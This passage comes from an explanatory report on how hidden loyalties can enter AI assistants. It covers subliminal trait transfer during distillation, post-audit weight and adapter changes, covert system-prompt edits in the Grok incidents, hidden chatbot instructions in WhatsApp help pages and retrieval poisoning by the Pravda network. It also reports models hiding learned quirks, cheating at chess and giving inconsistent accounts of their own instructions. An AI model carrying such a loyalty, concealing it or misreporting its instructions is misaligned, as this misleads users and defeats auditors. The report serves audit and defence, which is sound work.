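so   Δ_T · Δ_S = η |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0
```

The last line means that the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it, whatever the training text is about. In a model with different starting weights, the same change in the same positions has no particular meaning, so the argument doesn't apply.

Most experiments fit this account. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer of a letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to one from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

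But a preference can pass from teacher to student without a shared base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models. When teacher and student came from the same 160-million-parameter model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control in 97% of trials, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those successes. When they differed in both starting weights and training-data order, there was still an effect, but a much weaker one, with figures of 19% and 0.8 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes evidence of transfer between unrelated models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

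Researchers disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile product of adapters. The wolf preference fell to about 10% at an adapter rank of 512, and the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. The preference also fell to about 13% when they trained the student with Qwen's standard system prompt and tested it with none. But Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, so adapters can't fully explain the effect. In either case, because the effect can depend on the system prompt, an auditor should test an adapter with the instructions the ministry actually uses.

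Filtering the training text by meaning offers little protection. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the sentences had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 when their content contradicted the preference. A teacher may not need to write the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) passed a trait to a student through the scores it received from a judging model.

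### Could a loyalty pass the same way?

A loyalty is very different from a favourite animal because it has to appear in the right circumstances and favour the right party. Dubiński and colleagues listed secret loyalties among their concerns, but considered them hard to produce and measure reliably, so they tested simpler traits. The students in the table learned letter counting from the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, and the other two traits from lists of numbers.

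| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% (base model) |
| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% (male names) |
| Tries to cheat at chess | about 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% (base model) |

The French result is the closest to a loyalty, because the student learned a condition as well as a behaviour without seeing a name or a word of French. But it applied the rule less than a quarter of the time. In both the French and chess experiments, the students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than its text. With text alone, teaching the French rule took 50 times as many number lists, and the student never applied it more than 17% of the time.

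These experiments make it plausible that a simple loyalty, such as always recommending A when a certain condition holds, could transfer. They give little reason to expect a student to inherit the judgement needed to help A in unfamiliar situations. Nobody has yet shown either kind of loyalty passing through unrelated data.

Developers often train new models on text from older ones, a practice called distillation. If a loyalty can spread this way and somebody planted one in the older model, honest developers could unknowingly train the new model to serve the same principal.

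Auditors may be able to use the effect. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes training student models on the outputs of models with hidden quirks, then asking the students about themselves. The students described the quirks in considerable detail, and subliminal learning seems to account for most of this. For some quirks, confessions became common early in training and rarer later. The proposed explanation is that a student learns the quirk before it learns to conceal it.

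### Weights that change after the audit

An operator may alter a model after the audit for ordinary engineering reasons. The commonest is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. A model with 200 billion parameters takes about 400 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 200 at 8 bits. In a simple version, the software replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size s:

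```
w′ = s × round(w / s)
```

Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of s = 0.01 changes a weight of 0.137 to 0.14. No weight moves by more than s/2, and most answers should stay the same, but the rounded model is numerically different from the original. If A and B have nearly equal logits, the rounding can change which one the assistant names.

Rounding can also change an adapter's effect. If the adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 0.50, merging it and then rounding to the nearest 0.01 gives 0.50 again, so that part of the update is lost. Rounding may enlarge other parts. An operator who merges and compresses a model after the audit is therefore serving a version the auditor never tested, even if nobody meant any harm.

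A fine-tuning service can produce several versions of a model, so the auditor needs to know which one the ministry received. Microsoft's service, for example, saves a complete, usable version after each pass through the training data and keeps the latest three ready to deploy.

### What can be checked

The simplest check is to compare file fingerprints, or hashes. The auditor hashes the base model and every adapter tested, and the operator does the same for the files on the server. Even harmless compression changes the hash, so the auditor should either test the compressed file or compress the audited file the same way and compare hashes. Hashing the rest of the system, including its prompts and settings, takes more work.

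The operator also needs a register of the adapters in use. vLLM can list every loaded adapter with its base model and file location, and NVIDIA documents a similar command for its serving software. But these lists identify adapters by name, and a replacement can keep the old name. A useful register would record an adapter's hash each time the server loads it, and the log entry for each request would record which adapter the server used. The ministry could then ask for the log entry behind a particular bid comparison and check that the auditor had tested that file.

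Fingerprints can't show whether an adapter had a covert loyalty from the start. To judge that, an auditor needs to know who trained it, on which data and from which starting model. Microsoft's service puts the job's identifier in the finished model's name, so an auditor can trace the model to its training run. The customer can also set the seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Repeating the job with the same data, settings and seed should give the same model, with rare exceptions, so an auditor could check that the recorded data produced the adapter.

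If another model wrote some of the training data, the record should identify that model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where such data come from and testing the model that generated them, since the text itself may look innocent.

An unmerged adapter also allows a direct test that is impossible with a single finished model. The auditor can run the name swap from the hospital-bed example with the adapter on and off. If s₁ is the bid score with the adapter and s₀ the score without it, then

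```
adapter's effect = [s₁(x, A) − s₁(x, B)] − [s₀(x, A) − s₀(x, B)]
```

averaged over many bids, measures how much of the preference for A comes from the adapter. Any preference already in the base model cancels out.

Inspecting the update might reveal a loyalty that none of the test bids activates. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying subliminally acquired traits without the training data, by comparing a student model's adapter with directions that represent words in the base model. No one has tested whether this method would reveal a firm's name in an adapter with a conditional loyalty.

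Access controls reduce the number of people who could swap a file. Microsoft's service lets some users train models but allows only those with a higher role to deploy them, so deploying a loyal adapter could require two people. That protection disappears if the ministry's contractor gives both roles to the same employee.

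## What happens when someone changes the system prompt?

Editing the system prompt can change a product's answers for all its users within minutes, without changing the model's weights. The contractor wrote the ministry assistant's prompt in ordinary sentences, such as "Apply the ministry's scoring rules". Suppose the contractor adds "Where two bids are close, prefer the supplier with more years in the market", and A is the older firm. The next time an official opens the app, the assistant will favour A when bids are close, but a hash of the model's files will be unchanged.

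### How a system prompt works

A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the scaffold puts the system prompt at the start of the context every time. The model then draws its answer y from

```
P( y | s, u ; W )
```

where s is the system prompt, u is the rest of the context and W is the weights. An edit to s affects every request that includes it and leaves W as it was.

After pretraining alone, a model treats the system prompt as earlier text with no special authority. Developers give it authority in later training, using examples in which instructions conflict and the desired answer follows the higher-ranked one. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces a typical ranking, with system messages first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and tool results. If the official asks for an impartial comparison and the system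 prompt asks for a tilt towards A, the model is trained to follow the system prompt.

The developer can put basic rules in the system prompt, the operator adds instructions for the product, and some apps let users add preferences, which have the lowest priority. Users usually can't see what the developer and operator wrote.

Quick edits to the system prompt can also help fix problems. When GPT-4o became too flattering in 2025, OpenAI changed the prompt to reduce the flattery quickly.

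A loyalty in the prompt is easier to expose than one in the weights, because the model has the instruction in its context and may repeat it when a user asks. Forethought notes that direct questioning never exposed the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models. But many operators tell the model to keep its instructions private. Neumann, Pi and Singh quote a Microsoft template for operators in which the model declines to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

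### Chat templates

Open-weight models come with another file that can add standing text, called the chat template. Software follows the template's rules to join the system prompt and the messages into one sequence the model can read, with markers showing where each turn begins. The template works like a small program and can include sentences of its own. For example, the template for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models adds a line introducing the assistant as Qwen if the operator supplies no system prompt.

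Anyone who redistributes an open-weight model can edit its template without changing the weights. The ministry's auditor should therefore check the weights and compare the template with the developer's original. The auditor can also run a few fixed conversations through the template, including one with an empty system prompt, and read the full text it produces.

### February 2025: an instruction about Musk and Trump

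The best public record of what prompt edits can do comes from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that also answers posts on his social network, X. The company attributed three episodes in 2025 to instructions that should not have been there.

Al-Sibai recounts in *Get Grokked* that in February a user asked Grok 3 who spread the most disinformation on X and demanded to see its instructions. The instructions included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Latin Times (2025) quotes a user who posted the line on 23 February and said it came from the part of the prompt that deals with search results.

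Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the edit. Babuschkin blamed an unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI and had not asked anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. eWeek adds that code reviewers had missed it, and that the employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help". The reports say when the edit was discovered but not when it was made, so it is unclear how long the instruction was live, though Grok 3 had been out for less than a week. Babuschkin announced no new safeguards in the posts that Nolan quotes. He argued that the system had worked, because xAI let users read the prompt.

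This is the closest of the three episodes to a covert loyalty. The instruction has identifiable principals because it names the two people it protects, and according to Babuschkin, somebody wrote it to keep criticism of them out of Grok's answers. The two men could be its principals without knowing about it. It is less clear whether the instruction counts as disclosed. Anyone who thought to ask could read it, but xAI had not announced it, and a user who asked about misinformation would not have known that Grok was discarding sources. The account of who wrote it and why comes from xAI, which had an obvious interest in saying that Musk played no part.

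The loyalty was in the prompt and apparently nowhere else. Nolan asked Grok similar questions for an article published after the reversal, and it answered, "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation." An auditor who tested the weights with a neutral prompt would have found a model willing to criticise Musk.

### May 2025: "white genocide"

On 14 May, Grok began adding remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then added a paragraph about attacks on white farmers. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found no evidence for the genocide claim, which a South African court had called imagined earlier that year.

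xAI's explanation, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, was that someone had changed the prompt of the bot that replies on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. Users noticed because the replies were so plainly off the subject, and the broadcaster CNBC reproduced them. The problem lasted several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted longer, since the answers would have looked like ordinary opinions.

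Grok's answers about its instructions were incompatible. One answer, given to CNBC, was that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports another answer, that xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the claim as real.

Neither answer is good evidence. Grok wrote to Nolan and Smith that the problem had already been fixed, so the instruction was probably no longer in its context. The supposed order to accept the claim also fits poorly with Grok's HBO reply, which said that courts and experts attributed the attacks to general crime. A model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour without any record of the cause. Even an apparent copy of a prompt can mislead. On the page *14 posts tagged “grok”*, the programmer Simon Willison describes a user who seemed to have extracted the prompt of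 a later version, Grok 4 Heavy, but points out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. Grok's account in February was better evidence because Babuschkin confirmed the wording.

xAI promised three things after the May incident:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), whoever made the edit had got round the existing review process.
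- It would have a team on duty at all hours to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

The company did not say who made the edit or on whose orders. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* considers whether the edit was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest or a failed experiment, but finds no way to tell which. Musk had promoted similar claims himself, but there is no public evidence that he ordered the edit. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Grok often contradicted his political views, including on immigration, which makes a general loyalty to him unlikely.

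Nobody can say whether this was a covert loyalty without knowing who made the edit and why. The edit was deliberate and undisclosed, but it promoted a claim and named no beneficiary. It would have given Grok a principal to serve if an employee made it to advance Musk's politics, but not if the employee wanted to embarrass him.

### July 2025: antisemitic posts

xAI did publish prompts, although it was not the first large developer to do so, since Anthropic already published Claude's. heise online found mostly technical instructions in the first batch and no sign of political influence. The practice proved useful within two months. Over the 4 July weekend, outsiders could see new lines telling Grok to assume that the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek recounts.

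On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed something other than the new lines in the system prompt, which Willison at first thought were the cause.

According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to an "upstream code path" went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. Upstream code prepares what the model will read, and this update unexpectedly brought back a set of retired instructions. xAI therefore blamed code for adding the wrong text to Grok's context. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* confirms that the company attributed Grok's posts to the prompt, not the underlying language model.

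xAI said it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and then ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. These identified three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. On an extremist thread, the second line meant sounding like an extremist.

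None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or any person to be favoured. A reviewer reading the prompt sentence by sentence could reasonably have approved them all. They would have had to run the prompt on the kind of posts Grok receives to find the fault.

xAI's account may also excuse the model too easily. Willison cites the programmer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which also suggests a weakness in the model. The retired instructions may have set off the behaviour, but the weights determine how far a model will go along with such instructions.

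Grok's explanations were again unreliable. The explanation it gave users on the evening of 8 July was "an earlier model iteration", and a later one was that xAI had fixed a bug in old code. xAI said it had removed that code, restructured the system to prevent further abuse and published the new prompt. Willison found that the wording xAI blamed had never appeared in the company's published prompts. It is also not known who approved the update, why the old instructions were still in the code, or whether the lines from the holiday weekend contributed.

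By xAI's account, the July incident was not a covert loyalty, because nobody intended it and it served no principal. (Neumann, Pi and Singh write that the company blamed "unauthorized changes" in July, but xAI gave that explanation in May.) Musk did want to change Grok's politics, and Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* reports that the update was meant to correct what he called a "center-left bias". That slant was at least partly open, because he had announced an improved Grok on 4 July and the prompt lines from that weekend were public.

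xAI kept changing the published prompt. Neumann, Pi and Singh found that on 9 July xAI deleted a line about politically incorrect claims, and on 12 July it added a similar one. On 15 July, after users noticed Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions, the company added an instruction not to base answers on his stated beliefs. An auditor who read the prompt on 10 July would have had an outdated copy by 12 July.

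### What other companies' prompts contain

Grok's prompts became news because its failures were public. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited system prompts from 88 commercial products, including chatbots, coding assistants and search tools. They found that 34 of the products (38.6%) had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests.

Lin and colleagues first split each prompt into short passages, usually single sentences. A language model then proposes labels for each passage, protective or problematic, on eight dimensions such as truthfulness, privacy and neutrality. Six trained annotators screen the proposals, and three experts review what remains. A passage counts as problematic only if all three experts agree. The results rest on 2,420 labels, of which 2,346 were protective and 74 problematic. These labels cover 1,818 separate passages, since a passage can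 have a label on more than one dimension. The abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions, and Lin and colleagues do not explain why this differs from the total in the results.

Problematic instructions are therefore common across products but rare within any one prompt. By late 2025 the average prompt had more than 30,000 characters. The February instruction about Musk and Trump had 77:

```
77 / 30,000 ≈ 0.26%
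```

Someone reading the whole prompt could easily miss a sentence that short, which is a good reason to review each change separately too.

The figure of 38.6% does not measure covert loyalties. The most common fault, in 18.2% of products, concerned users' control over what the system does, and often occurred in coding assistants whose prompts told them to act without asking for confirmation. Other prompts told the model to deny being an AI or to use personal information without saying so. These instructions may serve the operator, but the audit has no label for whose interests an instruction advances. It also leaves out instructions that a product needs to work, so if a shop's assistant exists to recommend the shop's own brand, the audit might not label the line telling it to do so.

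The prompts came from six public collections of leaked or disclosed text, so some may be incomplete or out of date. The collections' maintainers told Lin and colleagues that they extract a prompt several times in separate conversations to check that the model isn't inventing it. For 50 of the 88 products, another collection also held a version, and in 22 of those cases the two versions matched by more than 70%. The other 38 products had no second copy. Companies that guard their prompts well are probably under-represented, and nobody knows whether their prompts are better or worse. The percentage therefore describes these 88 products and isn't an estimate for the whole market.

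The trend is mildly encouraging. The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% in the third, then rose to 29% in the fourth. Among xAI's main models, the number of problematic labels fell from six for Grok-2 to none for Grok-4, and was two for Grok-4.2.

### Bias from an ordinary fact about the user

A system prompt can bias answers even if it contains no instruction to favour anyone. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fact about the user has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. The study covered six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 50 demographic groups defined by characteristics such as religion, health and political opinion.

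In the first experiment, each model described all 50 groups to a user from each group in turn. The system prompt said "You are talking to" someone from that group, or the user's message said "I am" one. A separate program scored how negative each description was. If s_ij is the score when the model describes group j to a user from group i, then the bias is

```
B_j  = max over i of s_ij  −  min over i of s_ij
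Bias = average of B_j over the 50 groups
```

A high value means the description of a group depends heavily on who is asking. The table gives the bias when the fact is in the system prompt minus the bias when it is in the user's message.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | +0.127 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | +0.062 | +0.197 |
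| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | +0.227 | +0.335 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist. When the same fact was in the user's message instead, it described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on both left and right.

The second experiment is closer to the ministry's work. The models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, including loans, disaster relief and organ transplants. Neumann and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt said the user was Black, and A, B, C, D when the user said so. Four cases make six pairs, and the two rankings disagree only about B and C:

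```
τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67
```

Stating the user's identity outright in the system prompt moved rankings further from the baseline than stating it in the user's message did, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt only hinted at identity through the user's tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings moved further if the hints were in the user's message.

A flaw in the design weakens the conclusion about position. The system prompt also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message had no equivalent, so some of the difference may come from that instruction. Isolating the effect of position would require identical wording in both places. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

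The results still show that a short description of the user, together with an instruction to respect it, can change who comes first in a ranking. There was no principal and no intention to favour anyone. But a contractor could write "You are advising officials who value established national suppliers", and the line might help A without naming it. To test this, the auditor can run the name swap on the same bids with and without the line, as with an adapter, and see whether the gap between A and B changes.

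### Who should be able to read the prompt?

Neumann, Pi and Singh surveyed 109 people and found that they overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts and cared particularly about privacy and freedom from bias. Lin and colleagues report that nearly 90% wanted more transparency, and that over 70% gave trust as the main reason. The sample is small, and asking for transparency takes no effort, so the survey is weak evidence that many users would read a prompt if they could. But a few readers may be enough to expose a hidden instruction, since in February a single curious user exposed the one about Musk and Trump.

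Operators have some good reasons to keep their prompts secret. A published prompt can help people get around safety rules, and it shows competitors how a product works. Lin and colleagues propose that companies submit their prompts to independent auditors, who would keep the text confidential and publish whether it passed. This would be a reasonable compromise for the ministry as long as the contractor also sent every later edit to the auditor, since a certificate is of little use once the prompt has changed.

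Law could make the contractor answerable for what the prompt contains. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues that the developers and operators of AI agents should owe users a legal duty of loyalty, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. Under such a duty, a hidden preference for A could be a breach even if everything the assistant said about the bids was true. Lin and colleagues describe a different kind of case, in which a Shanghai court sent two developers to prison for rewriting system prompts so that a companion app would produce prohibited content.

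Day to day, the ministry could keep a history of who changed which line and require a second person to approve every edit. The Grok incidents suggest where this might fail. Reviewers missed the February edit, someone bypassed review in May, and the July text came in through a code update. So the ministry should also keep the full text the model received for each bid comparison, including anything the code or the chat template added.

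That record should include the details filled in for each user. Willison describes a 2024 test by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Instructions elsewhere in the context could make Grok answer people differently depending on who or where they were. If the ministry's prompt contains similar details, an auditor who tests it only from a blank account could miss a preference that appears when a procurement official logs in.

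## Can the documents and search results a chatbot reads carry a loyalty?

An assistant that looks things up can favour a firm because of what it finds. The contractor controls the ministry assistant's system prompt, but many other people write the bids, web pages and trade articles that the assistant reads, and some of them work for firm A.

### From question to passages

Retrieval starts before anyone asks a question. The software cuts each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, and a small neural network turns every passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the official asks which firm delivers hospital beds on time, the network turns the question into a vector q as well, and the software compares it with the vector d of each passage:

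```
similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)
```

A value near 1 means the question and passage are about much the same thing, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. An assistant that searches the web instead writes a search query and takes the search engine's results. Many products combine the two methods, and some use another model to reorder the top results.

Only the top few passages enter the context, and the model writes its answer with those in front of it:

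```
retrieved  =  the k passages in (C − X) with the highest r(q, d)
answer     ~  P( y | system prompt, question, retrieved ; W )
```

When the training data hardly cover a subject, such as two makers of hospital beds, the model may have little information beyond the retrieved passages. If those passages conflict, it may still rely on only one of them, as the models in Assefa and Cho's tests did.

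### Four levers

Anyone who wants the assistant to favour A can change what is in the corpus, how the system ranks it, which sources the system blocks, or what instructions the documents contain.

Changing the corpus doesn't require any false statements. The contractor could leave out the ministry's reports on A's late deliveries, or A could publish many pages about its punctuality.

Ranking can have the same effect even if every document stays in place. Suppose the system puts the three highest-scoring passages into the chatbot's context, and adds 0.06 to the score of any passage written in the past year. The scores below are invented.

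| Passage | Similarity | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Old ministry report on B's punctual deliveries | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Old ministry report on A's late deliveries | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| A's new bid | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| A's new brochure | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| B's new bid | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Without the bonus for recent documents, the model reads A's bid and both ministry reports. With the bonus, it reads A's brochure instead of the ministry's report on A, which describes A's late deliveries. Preferring recent documents is a sensible default, and whoever chose it may never have heard of A. A ranking rule that helps A is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended to help A.

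Blocking removes a source however well it ranks, and developers have good reasons to do it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, excluded the Pravda network and other outlets under EU sanctions from its model's training data. But a block list can also protect someone from criticism, as Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump did. Practice differs between products. According to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026), Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from sanctioned Russian outlets such as RT and Sputnik, and three produced full summaries with links and quotes. The requests named the outlets, so nobody was misled about the source.

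Finally, a document can contain instructions to the model. Firm A might put one in its bid, hoping the model will obey it despite its training. An operator can also use its own documents to give the model instructions.

### The notes in WhatsApp's help pages

On 8 October 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting old posts and messages, noticed text in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that never appeared on screen. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, by Redact's founder (Saltman, 2026), reports that the company then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the blocks were near a page element named HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude. "LLM" stands for large language model, so the name suggests that WhatsApp's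 software adds these blocks when it passes a page to a chatbot.

The first of the two blocks that stood out was on the page about deleting an account, which users can do only inside the app on their main phone. According to a visible note for people who have lost the phone or the number, WhatsApp deletes a deactivated account after 30 days and generally deletes an inactive one after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The hidden text repeated these periods and included orders for the chatbot not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually and not to recommend using a different phone with an active number. It also included this order: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

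The second block, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. From then on, the chatbot was not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss whether the company was liable, or refer to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, even if the user raised them first. It was to refer legal questions to a qualified professional.

Most of the other blocks were mundane. Some pointed to other support channels, and some explained how refunds work (Cornelißen, 2026, *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*). A few protected users, including an order never to suggest entering a false age, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026). A few others resembled the two above, such as one on the deactivation page that described waiting as "the ONLY correct answer" for someone who had lost their number.

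Redact saw both notes on the evening of 15 October. By the early hours of 18 October, WhatsApp had removed all 102 blocks without changing the visible pages. Internet Archive copies of the deletion page contained the hidden text on 9 October but not on 18 October, so the evidence doesn't depend on Redact, which has a business interest in stories about how hard it is to delete data.

WhatsApp gave its explanation to the magazine WIRED, which published its report on 19 October, the same day as Redact. As Saltman relays it, the company said that the notes were instructions for the chatbot that answers people who message WhatsApp Support, and that a bug, since fixed, had made them show up in the pages. A spokesperson said that WhatsApp wants its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". The company therefore confirmed that the instructions were real,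 but the bug doesn't explain why WhatsApp wrote them. Their removal from the public pages also doesn't show whether the chatbot still receives them another way.

### Product scoping or covert loyalty?

Companies routinely limit what a support chatbot talks about. A chatbot that misstates the GDPR could harm the user and expose WhatsApp to a claim, and a human agent might well work from a similar script. The second block fits this explanation quite well, because it barred the chatbot from saying whether WhatsApp was responsible for any damage and referred the user to a lawyer.

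The explanation fits the first block poorly. Telling people that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe does the same. The Hacker News quotes the passage, which names the Irish Data Protection Commission, and notes that the right to complain comes from Article 77 of the GDPR. The block kept this information from people who could not delete their accounts themselves, the ones most likely to need it. It contained no instruction in the user's favour to balance the restriction.

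On the three-part test, the candidate principal is WhatsApp, and users could not see the instruction. They knew they were talking to WhatsApp's own chatbot, and most people would expect it to favor the company somewhat. But few would guess that it had been told not to mention a right that the company publishes elsewhere. Somebody wrote the sentence deliberately, but their intention is uncertain. They may have been applying a cautious lawyer's general rule, or they may have wanted fewer complaints to reach the regulator. The first block is a borderline case of covert loyalty, and the second is closer to ordinary scoping.

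Nobody has shown that the chatbot followed the instructions. Redact read them but did not test the chatbot's answers. While the notes were live, a simple test would have been to ask the chatbot many times how to get an account deleted after losing a phone, with and without the instructions in its context, and count how often each set of answers mentioned a regulator. WhatsApp could still run this test.

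### The Pravda network and the gaps it fills

WhatsApp wrote its own documents, but the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites supplies documents to other companies' products. Its pages also turn up in training archives. In March 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

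According to the AI Incident Database's copy of the full report (2025), NewsGuard put 15 false claims spread by the network to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request for misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Seven chatbots cited Pravda articles. One of them cited an article dated 20 February 2025 in an audit published on 6 March. No developer could have pretrained and released a model on that article in two weeks, so the text must have come through search.

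The Pravda network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month, which is good evidence that people are not its main audience. The French agency Viginum found that the network uses search optimisation, so it influences both which documents are available to retrieve and how highly they rank. Its claims can also reach a chatbot through more trusted pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites, and an assistant that retrieves such an article may repeat the claim and credit Wikipedia.

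The 33% figure overstates what the audit can show about the network's influence. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if the answer included a warning, and a third of the prompts deliberately asked for falsehoods. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a Pravda story containing one, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Some of these came from two chatbots that never cite sources. In other cases the chatbot may have found the claim elsewhere, because the network mostly republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators.

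Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offered a different explanation: data voids. A data void is a topic that reliable sources barely cover, so whatever material exists, good or bad, appears at the top of search results. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

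If flooding the web had given chatbots a general pro-Kremlin slant, Pravda links should have appeared for all kinds of questions. They appeared only for narrow ones:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| 5 taken from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 matched to obscure claims in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a shortage of good information, not successful manipulation. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation.

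Their evidence is also limited because they used only 13 prompts, and repeating each one 32 times doesn't make them more varied. Their test came about six weeks after NewsGuard's report, so companies may already have dealt with the claims in it. Gaps can also close without companies doing anything, as fact-checkers write about a claim. In November 2025, a University of Technology Sydney commentary, UTS (2025), described a retest of two of NewsGuard's prompts in which ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the claims and linked to fact-checks.

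A data void explains why a planted page gets into an answer, but not why someone planted it. An article in Riddle, an online journal about Russia, compares the two audits and argues that the two explanations are compatible. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that both are at work. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular voids, but they doubt that this one does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media cover the subject. An operation that publishes millions of articles will still fill many voids, even if it doesn't target any.

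The network nearly meets the definition of a covert loyalty. Its likely principal is the Russian state, it is probably meant to influence chatbots, and its sites pose as independent news outlets. But the chatbot itself has no preference for Russia. It relies on whatever it finds, so a maker of hospital beds could benefit in the same way by publishing pages on a subject no one else had written about.

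### Newer measurements

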